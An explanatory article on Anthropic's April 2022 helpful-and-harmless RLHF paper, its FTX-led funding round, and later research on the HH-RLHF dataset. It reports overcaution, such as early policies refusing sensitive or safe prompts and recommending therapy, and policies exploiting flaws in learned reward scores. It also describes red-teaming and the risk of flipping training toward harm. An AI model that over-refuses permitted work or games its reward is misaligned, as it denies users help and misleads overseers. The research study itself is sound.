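# Anthropic in April 2022: the helpful and harmless assistant paper and the FTX-led Series B

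## Anthropic in April 2022: the company, the paper and the funding round

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the Claude family of language models. In April 2022 it was little more than a year old, had about 40 staff and sold nothing. On 12 April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how they had trained a language model to help its users and refuse harmful requests. They used a large set of choices that hired workers had made between pairs of the model's answers, and published part of that data online for other researchers. On 29 April the company announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence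 for fraud. FTX's shares in Anthropic passed to court-supervised managers, who sold them to repay FTX's creditors well before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026.

### The company

Dario Amodei, vice president of research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 after nearly five years there. OpenAI's notice of the departure credited Amodei with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that had made the company well known. It also said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research", a line that readers of the forum LessWrong highlighted in the discussion under *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*.

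Amodei's sister Daniela, until then OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, was one of those colleagues. AI Business, in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), counted at least nine more. Contrary Research, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm, says 14 people eventually followed Dario Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, names seven co-founders, including the two Amodeis.

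Dario Amodei has attributed the break to two beliefs the group shared. One was that models keep improving, almost without limit, as developers use more computing power to train them. The other was that scale does not give a model values, so somebody has to work separately on alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what people want. This is a founder's account, quoted by Contrary Research in an investor's profile of the company, and it leaves out any quarrels there were. It does fit Anthropic's first-year publications, which were largely about how model behaviour changes with size.

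The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the original wording of that purpose in a 2021 incorporation document. The company was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

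Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Some accounts give May 2021, when the company introduced itself to the public. On 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first main sale of shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other named investors were James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The money was for computing-heavy research and for prototypes of "reliable and steerable" systems. Dario Amodei said that the company expected to concentrate on research for the time being. It did so, and first released Claude to the public in March 2023, almost a year after the events of April 2022.

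### How a model learns from people's choices

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its makers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

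However, continuing a web page is a different task from helping a person. A raw model given a question may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on web pages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the next-word objective misaligned because a model can be very good at it and still produce false or abusive text or fail to follow the request. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour its developers want.

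In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this training does not distinguish between a made-up fact and a slightly odd choice of word, and that the model learns to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two outputs from a model and say which is better. A second model, the preference model (OpenAI's researchers call it a reward model), learns to score outputs so that the scores predict those choices. The first model, called the policy, then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly.

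The idea is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, both later founders of Anthropic, were among the authors. A contractor watched two clips of the software's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. From these choices a network learned a score r for any clip, on the assumption that

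P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The chance that the person picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher and 88% when A scores two points higher. Chess ratings likewise predict the odds of a win from the difference between two players' ratings. Training adjusts the network's scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The team also allowed for raters answering at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

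The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did, and each experiment with real people took only 30 minutes to five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Christiano and colleagues also found that they had to keep collecting choices while the policy was learning. Otherwise the policy could exploit weaknesses in the learned score, which has remained a problem with the method.

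Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, again including Dario Amodei, applied the method to text. They collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a preference model to them and trained a policy against it. Readers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced it by only about five percentage points.

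Two other parts of that work matter for what Anthropic did later. First, the team subtracted a penalty from the preference model's score. The penalty grew as the policy moved away from the model it had started as, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text. This kept the policy from drifting into kinds of writing the preference model had never seen, where its scores would have been unreliable. Second, the team published all its comparisons so that others could train on them.

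On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that models trained with the method, called InstructGPT, had become the default for its paying customers. Ouyang and colleagues published the details in March. Forty contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked competing outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a preference model, then trained a policy against it. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the ordinary GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The trained models did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, but mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of it.

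InstructGPT was not trained in when to refuse requests. OpenAI conceded that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

Anthropic had by then set itself a goal that included refusal. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed in December 2021 to call an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task, asks for details that are missing and steers a user away from a bad plan. Honesty covers accuracy and also calibration: an assistant that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and it should not pretend to abilities it lacks. A harmless assistant avoids insult and discrimination and politely refuses to help with something like building a bomb. Askell and colleagues admitted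 that all three criteria are partly subjective and that they collide, most plainly when a user wants help in hurting somebody else. Ouyang and colleagues took over the three words for InstructGPT. (Amanda Askell is an author of both papers, having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.)

For the December experiments, two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before whatever a user typed. This alone improved behaviour, especially in larger models, whose other abilities hardly suffered. The team could also train a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it, a technique called context distillation. But Askell and colleagues expected prompting to reach its limits, since a model that imitates an honest-sounding expert may still imply that it can book a flight. They had more hope for preference models, which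 clearly beat imitation on tasks where answers range from worse to better, but showed little advantage where an answer is simply right or wrong. They did not yet use a preference model to train a policy.

### The paper of 12 April

Bai and colleagues took that step in a paper with 31 authors. Anthropic had about 40 people, so the paper was a large part of what the company was doing at the time. Their workers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some asked for help with ordinary written tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others did red-teaming, in which they tried to draw out something harmful, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply. Preference models trained on both kinds of choice then supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

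The team mostly set aside honesty, the third of the December criteria, because they believed methods other than human feedback might teach it better. They saw the harmlessness training as the main difference from InstructGPT. They also retrained their models about once a week on new human preference data. They reported that large models improved on most standard tests after the training, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had had to work around a loss in performance.

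Anthropic released the dataset, which researchers know as HH-RLHF, in parts. Only the helpfulness comparisons were public when the paper appeared, and Bai and colleagues promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. They had used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, and they hoped such releases would become standard practice.

### The funding round of 29 April

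Seventeen days after the paper came out, Anthropic announced its Series B, its second main sale of shares. The round raised $580 million, more than four and a half times as much as the first, and brought the company's total funding to $704 million. A round that large normally takes longer than seventeen days to arrange, so the paper's publication is unlikely to have prompted it.

Bankman-Fried was 30 and had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. In 2017 he co-founded Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit, and in 2019 he co-founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell them. His interest in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out where money or labour will do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI is one of the most likely causes of a global catastrophe. Some choose well-paid careers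 so they can give their earnings away, and Bankman-Fried was the best-known of these. For someone with those beliefs, a company of former OpenAI researchers who said their purpose was safety was an obvious place to put money, and unlike a donation, it might earn a return.

Two of the other investors came from the same business: Caroline Ellison, who helped to run Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research were returning from the Series A, but Anthropic did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt this time. The Center was a funder that later took the name Polaris Ventures, according to Leo and Pablo, who edited the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Anthropic. Little is on record about McClave. AI Business had linked the name to a firm called Infotech, and Anthropic did not describe McClave in either announcement. Anthropic also did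 not disclose how much each investor had paid or what share of the company they received.

The stated purpose was to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of models that need a great deal of computing power. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) illustrates the scale of such hardware with a Microsoft supercomputer that OpenAI was using, which had 10,000 graphics cards and 285,000 processor cores. Anthropic argued that some behaviour appears only in large models, often suddenly, and that nobody can study its safety without such models. Dario Amodei spoke of examining the "unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". The same equipment would also make the company's models more capable. Amodei said that Anthropic was gradually assembling the pieces of "usable, integrated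 AI systems", though there was no mention of a product or customers.

Anthropic cited its work on the inner mechanisms of small language models and its analysis of sudden jumps in performance as evidence of progress. It also cited its baseline techniques from December, the reinforcement learning that followed, and the release of a dataset to help other laboratories train models "more aligned with human preferences".

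## How the assistant was trained and tested

Bai and colleagues followed the procedure that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries, but applied it to conversations in which a user could ask for anything that can be done in text.

### Collecting the choices

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, supplied about 80% of the data, and freelancers from Upwork supplied the rest. A worker typed a message to a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The team threw out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

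The team deliberately kept the instructions loose. It told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It did not expect them to check facts, and they often picked replies with broken web links. At first, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers vetted these workers by reading their conversations for variety and sophistication, without checking their choices. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with earlier projects, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

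The data came in three batches, which differ in how the replies arose.

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-16 | The same kind of model, with a preference model selecting among its drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies from reinforcement learning, retrained about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

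In best-of-16 sampling, a model drafts 16 replies and a preference model selects the one it scores highest. This gave workers better replies without changing the model that wrote them. The team grouped the first two batches as the "static" data and used them for most of its experiments.

### Fitting the preference models

The team trained preference models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Each started as an ordinary language model. It then learned from comparisons that the researchers had assembled from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally from the workers' choices, in a single pass to limit memorisation. The finished model takes in a conversation and gives one number, r, for the last reply. The gap between two such numbers gives the odds, by the rule from the Atari experiments of 2017 in a different arrangement:

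P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If reply A scores 2.5 and reply B scores 1.5, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. In chess, a player with a 73% expected score has a 174-point Elo lead. The team could therefore convert score gaps to Elo points by multiplying them by 174, and it ranked its models that way.

The largest preference model, trained on 80,000 helpfulness comparisons, predicted the workers' choices about 72% of the time. The probabilities it assigned were also accurate when it was trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly too cautious when it was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Accuracy was lower when both replies were good. The final preference model predicted 74% of test comparisons correctly in the base batch, 70% in the best-of-16 batch and 67% in the online batch. Good replies differ from each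 other in subtler ways, and the data contained fewer of them.

The preference model chose the better answer 86% of the time on a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written, while people had averaged 75% in another laboratory's test. The few mistakes it made with high confidence all concerned honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model strongly favoured a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors over a reply in which the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search.

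### Training the policy

The policy began as a context-distilled model, the kind that had written the replies in the base batch. For practice it received 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and another 369,000 that a large language model had written after seeing about ten human examples. It wrote one reply to each, and the reward for that reply was

reward = preference score − 0.001 × KL divergence from the starting policy

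The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the preference model scores them. PPO compares each reward with an estimate of the usual reward for such a prompt, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the word choices in better-than-usual replies more probable and those in worse ones less probable. A few lucky scores could otherwise push the policy far in a bad direction, so PPO limits each step. Once the probability of a word has moved by about 20%, the training objective gives no further reward for moving it in the same direction. The policy then writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

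The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, and a score gap of 0.1 changes the predicted odds only from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal policy under such a reward, which multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(score / penalty weight) and rescales the results to add up to one. With a weight of 0.001, scoring just 0.01 higher than another reply multiplies a reply's relative probability by about 22,000. A policy that reached this ideal would write almost nothing but top-scoring replies. PPO's small steps and the decision to stop training must have been the main reasons the 2022 policies did not reach it.

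Later work partly supports the remark. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs from 2025 that dropped the penalty. Those runs trained models to reason, and at least one used fixed rules to decide the reward. A rule that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, so the success of those runs is only weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary when training a model for conversation.

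### When a higher score stops meaning a better reply

Christiano and colleagues had already seen policies exploit weaknesses in a learned score, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. To find out when this begins, Bai and colleagues split the static data in half and fitted a separate preference model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second only to check the policy's replies, which avoided paying for more human judgements.

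The two preference models' scores for the policy rose together for about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks in the first model's half of the data. Larger preference models were more robust than small ones. The two models had the same design and learned from the same pool of workers, so they could share blind spots that the test would miss.

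In a stricter check, workers compared successive versions of the final policy. They preferred the trained versions, but by clearly less than the preference model had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the preference model had scored single replies at the end of conversations written by other models, whereas the workers talked to the policy from the beginning.

The team also noticed a regularity. For much of training, the reward rose almost in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence, so that twice the gain cost about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues offered a reason. KL divergence is zero when the policy has not changed and positive whenever it has, so the starting point is a minimum, and close to a minimum a smooth quantity grows with the square of the distance. Reward has no minimum or maximum there, because nobody had yet optimised the starting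 policy for it, and so it grows in plain proportion to the distance. If δ is the size of the change, and a and b are constants:

reward gain ≈ a × δ, and KL ≈ b × δ², so reward gain ≈ (a / √b) × √KL

Under this explanation, a straight line is a sign that training has changed the model only slightly. The team wondered whether such changes only bring out behaviour the model already had, and whether the line might be an upper limit on what any training could gain.

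Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, took up the square root as their measure of distance and asked what happens to real quality along the way. Human judgements cost too much for this, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised policies against the smaller ones. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

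true score = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score climbs, levels off and eventually falls. The score that the policy trains on meanwhile keeps rising, roughly in line with d. A straight line like the one from April 2022 can therefore continue after the replies have begun to get worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, while with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

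Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the guess about an upper limit is right if extreme scores among the starting policy's replies are about as rare as in a bell curve, or rarer. In that case, the gain cannot exceed a constant times √KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple then derived the exact best possible gain for any distribution of scores. It equals the penalty weight times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They present this as disproving the square-root law, but the two formulas give the same answer when scores follow a bell curve. The square-root law is thus a special case, and a reasonable one for the early part of training.

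In their experiments on summarising and on safe replies, best-of-N sampling came close to the theoretical limit, and PPO fell well short of it at every distance they tested. Results from Bai and colleagues in 2022 hinted at this. The team judged, very roughly, that their final policies did at least as well as best-of-64 sampling, which needs a KL divergence of only about 4. But best-of-64 requires the model to write 64 replies for every one the user sees, while PPO needs its extra computation only once, during training.

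The amount of data also limits the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In the simplest form of this law, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 12%. The paper's tests used up to 300,000 comparisons and, like Gao's, used a large model in place of people.

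### Retraining every week

More comparisons of the same kind would therefore have brought slow progress. Bai and colleagues thought the preference models became unreliable at high scores because the models had been trained on so few high-scoring replies. To get more, they trained the best policy they could, let workers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy from scratch. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, so they kept several versions of the policy in use at once to preserve some variety.

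Workers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained only on the static data. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To separate these effects, the team did two training runs with identical settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the base batch. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches, and workers clearly preferred its policy. The gain therefore came from the kind of data rather than the amount. It is less certain how much of the gain came from weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling and the workers may have become more skilled as the project went on.

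In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit the 2022 paper with introducing this kind of repeated training, which they studied over four rounds in simulation. After a single round, policies that had moved far from their starting point fell below their initial scores. Each further round narrowed the gap between the score used in training and the true score. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. The most reliable method was to pool the data from all rounds and restart the policy from its original state each time, as Anthropic had done. The simulated policy had only 410 million parameters, and a model again stood in for the human judges, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a large assistant.

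### What the tests found

Bai and colleagues looked for an alignment tax by running their models through six standard tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models lost ability, in some cases severely. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot questions, which come without worked examples, and did about as well as before when the prompt contained examples. The exception was TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, on which even the large models did not improve. The small models may have lost ability partly because nearly all the human feedback used in training concerned replies from 52-billion-parameter models.

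Anthropic's researchers answered the question of whether alignment training damages ability with "an almost-categorical no". That was too broad, because InstructGPT, a larger model, had lost some ability, partly in translation, which Anthropic's six tests did not cover. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later study that found losses in translation and reading comprehension, and work on reasoning models in which greater safety was associated with a greater loss of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how developers train and test a model, and that developers should measure ability and safety together instead of assuming a loss. The 2022 result is good evidence that the loss is avoidable, at least for large models on tests like Anthropic's.

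Programming was a harder case because the workers' conversations contained hardly any code. The team gave the usual conversation training to models already trained on Python from GitHub. On HumanEval, a test in which models complete short Python functions that are then run, the small models got worse and the large ones modestly better. Placing a prompt with a couple of coding examples before the task worked slightly better still. The training also gave no advantage when the prompt contained faulty code, although a helpful assistant ought to write correct code anyway. In a separate experiment, large preference models trained on both summaries and conversations judged each as well as models trained on that kind alone.

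TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks the true answer to questions that invite a common misconception. Training raised the large models' scores, and the gains grew with model size, perhaps because workers had been told that lying is unhelpful. But training closed only a little less than half the gap between a plain model given no examples and one given 50. In tests for social bias, the trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group, but their associations between gender and occupation stayed close to those of the models they were trained from. The researchers worried that they might have aligned the models only "on the surface".

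To compare its model with people, Anthropic hired writers with good records on Upwork to write high-quality conversations between a user and an assistant. It then removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had the model write 17 alternatives. Workers chose between the writer's reply and the alternative that the preference model ranked in the middle. They chose the model's reply about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 42 Elo points. A version trained only on helpfulness won 51% of the time.

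Bai and colleagues asked readers to treat this result with caution. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", common and vague enough to suit a language model, and few of the conversations resembled ones in which a person would need real help. Workers could also miss errors, and their feedback cannot teach the model to avoid mistakes they don't notice. When asked where the word "gaol" comes from, for example, the model gave a fluent answer with small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to find. The researchers, who had spent tens or hundreds of hours with the models, expected to find many questions that a human would answer better, such as whether five is greater than seven, to which the model said yes.

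## The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and later use of the data

The workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations, but one preference model had to learn both, even though the two goals sometimes collide.

### How large the conflict was

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of red-teaming comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse on the other kind than the 50% expected from guessing, which means they had learned to prefer the wrong replies. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons favours replies that do what the user asks, and in a red-teaming conversation that is often the reply the worker marked as more harmful. A model trained only on red-teaming comparisons probably favours replies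 that do very little, which doesn't help someone who wants help with an essay.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons learned to judge both. The large models did better on both at once, and the exact proportions affected them less. In a related test, the team kept the data fixed and varied the weight given to mistakes on the red-teaming comparisons during training. Raising that weight from one to ten lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. The researchers suspected that a preference model first identifies the kind of conversation and then applies the standard for that kind. Large models may be better at telling a harmful request from a reasonable one.

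The conflict also appeared in the policies. Those trained only for helpfulness were much easier to talk into harmful behaviour, but workers who judged helpfulness alone preferred them to policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Why the early policies refused too much

Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, which made the policies much less useful.

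Bai and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to refuse. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good harmlessness score, and a policy only has to recognise harmful requests to use it well. Being helpful takes far more skill. Training therefore over-optimised the policy for harmlessness, pushing its harmlessness scores to the top of the range found in the workers' comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary part of their range and still had a lot of room to improve.

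More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the worker picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and the conversation continued from that one, so it tended to get worse. As a result, the data had many examples of behaviour to avoid but hardly any good answers to harmful requests. The team wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with the request and may try to talk the person out of it, but after the first turn the policies had almost no examples of this to learn from.

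Anthropic collected the data this way partly because it was also studying harmful behaviour for its own sake and wanted workers to be able to trick the models completely. In early trials it had tried the opposite rule, asking workers to provoke the model and then choose the least harmful reply, but some workers found this confusing and made mistakes.

To address this, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changed the balance between the two goals but did not supply the missing examples, and the researchers said the problem was only partly resolved. The final model still showed traces of it. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the model replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters, though it gave a full and sensible answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. Bai and colleagues advised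 others training harmless models to have workers choose replies that move the conversation in a better direction. They planned to do the same, but expected some conflict between the two goals to remain.

The team also tested a way to detect harmful requests with little or no harmlessness data. They recorded the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces when it reads ordinary helpfulness prompts, then measured how far a new prompt's list was from these, adjusting for correlations between the numbers. In the best case, a random red-teaming prompt was farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94%. A developer could use such a detector to block requests, but it would also block some that are harmless but unusual, and it cannot teach a model how to explain a refusal.

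### The case for publishing the data

The red-teaming comparisons went online some time after the helpfulness ones. Bai and colleagues wanted such releases to become normal because researchers cannot check one another's results while each company keeps its data to itself, and because mistakes will become more serious as AI systems spread. Companies may decline to share data that come from their users' private conversations. The researchers' answer was to collect alignment data separately from commercial data, so that privacy would not prevent sharing. They feared that AI overall would become less safe if companies treated alignment data as a competitive advantage.

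Anthropic's researchers also suggested, as one speculative possibility, that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect people's preferences about AI behaviour, with more of society involved in the decisions. They wrote that private companies were then making these decisions "in an opaque manner", an unusual criticism for a company to publish about its own industry.

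Their treatment of misuse was less convincing. They accepted that people could use language models to do harm, but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". Shortly afterwards, they warned that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. This had already happened by accident in an earlier experiment with GPT-2, when a bug reversed the score and the model learned to write fluent text with a negative tone. The red-teaming comparisons record which of two replies is more harmful, so they would be useful to someone who wanted to do this on purpose. Publishing them carried that risk, though the benefits may well have been greater.

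The researchers also warned users of the data that their method of collecting red-teaming comparisons was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and pointed to their analysis of the over-cautious policies. Developers had still trained more than 200 models on the data by the time outside researchers audited it, and other papers had cited the work more than 1,000 times.

### What an outside audit found

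In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, examined the contents of HH-RLHF, trained models on it and looked at how other researchers had used it. They revised the paper in 2025.

The researchers read 400 red-teaming conversations to work out a set of categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 replies that the dataset treats as the harmless choice. Only 11.8% were acceptable: the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and counted as the harmless choice only because the alternative was worse.

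These figures matter less for the data's original purpose, which was to train a preference model. The workers had picked the more harmful reply, so the "harmless" one is only the reply they passed over, and nobody had judged it good. A preference model learns from the difference between two replies, so it can learn something true even when both are bad. But the audit does measure the weakness that Anthropic had described. Only about one choice in eight showed a proper way to deal with a harmful request, and nearly half rewarded a reply in which the assistant did nothing useful.

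The red-teaming prompts also varied widely in seriousness. Some workers asked about violent crime or bestiality, while others asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Every comparison has the same weight, and no label shows how serious the harm is. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that privacy leaks, racism and instructions for crimes need different remedies, and that grouping them together makes each harder to address.

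The researchers trained three small language models to see what a model learns from the data. The models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia and OPT, date from before safety training became widespread, and the last two have just under 3 billion parameters each. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model from comparisons without a separate preference model. They tested the results on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that look alarming because of a word or topic in them. They repeated the training on the helpfulness data alone, and on a version of the full dataset that left out every conversation whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

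| Model | Prompts refused | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1% | 34% | 23% |
| Pythia | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44% | 39% |
| Pythia | Safe | 0.1% | 16% | 17% |
| OPT | Unsafe | 1.0% | 63% | 59% |
| OPT | Safe | 0.1% | 26% | 21% |

Models trained on the red-teaming data learned to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, but GPT-2 still refused a third of the safe prompts. Refusal rates also varied with the group mentioned. In a further test, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

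A likely reason is that some groups appear mostly in hostile conversations. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness part. Removing conversations with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, which supports this explanation, though the remaining refusals must have other causes.

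The audit has several weaknesses. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and only one person judged each, although the categories depend on judgement. All three models were small and old. The researchers chose them so that any caution must have come from HH-RLHF, but Anthropic had found that large preference models handle the conflict better, so a large model might have refused fewer safe prompts. The test for refusals looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would also count apologies for not understanding the question, which became common after training on the full data. Finally, the first step of the training taught the models to imitate all the preferred replies in the dataset. Just over a quarter of these came from the red-teaming part, where the audit found that most were harmful or unhelpful. In April 2022, Anthropic had used the comparisons to train a preference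 model and had not trained its policy to imitate the preferred replies. The audit is therefore better evidence of how other people's models may behave after training on this dataset than of how Anthropic's own assistant behaved.

Chehbouni and colleagues blame some of these problems on Anthropic's decision not to define harm. Bai and colleagues deliberately left it undefined because they were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe values, which they thought researchers should not do alone. They also expected human feedback to be most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down as rules, and they hoped that a varied crowd would produce better data than a smaller, carefully checked group. This approach was reasonable for testing a method but a poor basis for a general safety dataset, because the crowd's intuitions included mistakes, such as treating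 alphabet soup as a harmful subject.

The audit also covered 100 of the most relevant papers that cited the 2022 work. Fewer than half were about safety. Most of those that used the data did so as a benchmark for ways of training on human preferences. Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, generally describing reduced helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. They rarely mentioned that Anthropic had attributed part of the trade-off to its own method of collecting data.

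### Constitutional AI

Anthropic addressed the problem in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The method kept about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's. For harmlessness, people provided only a list of 16 principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

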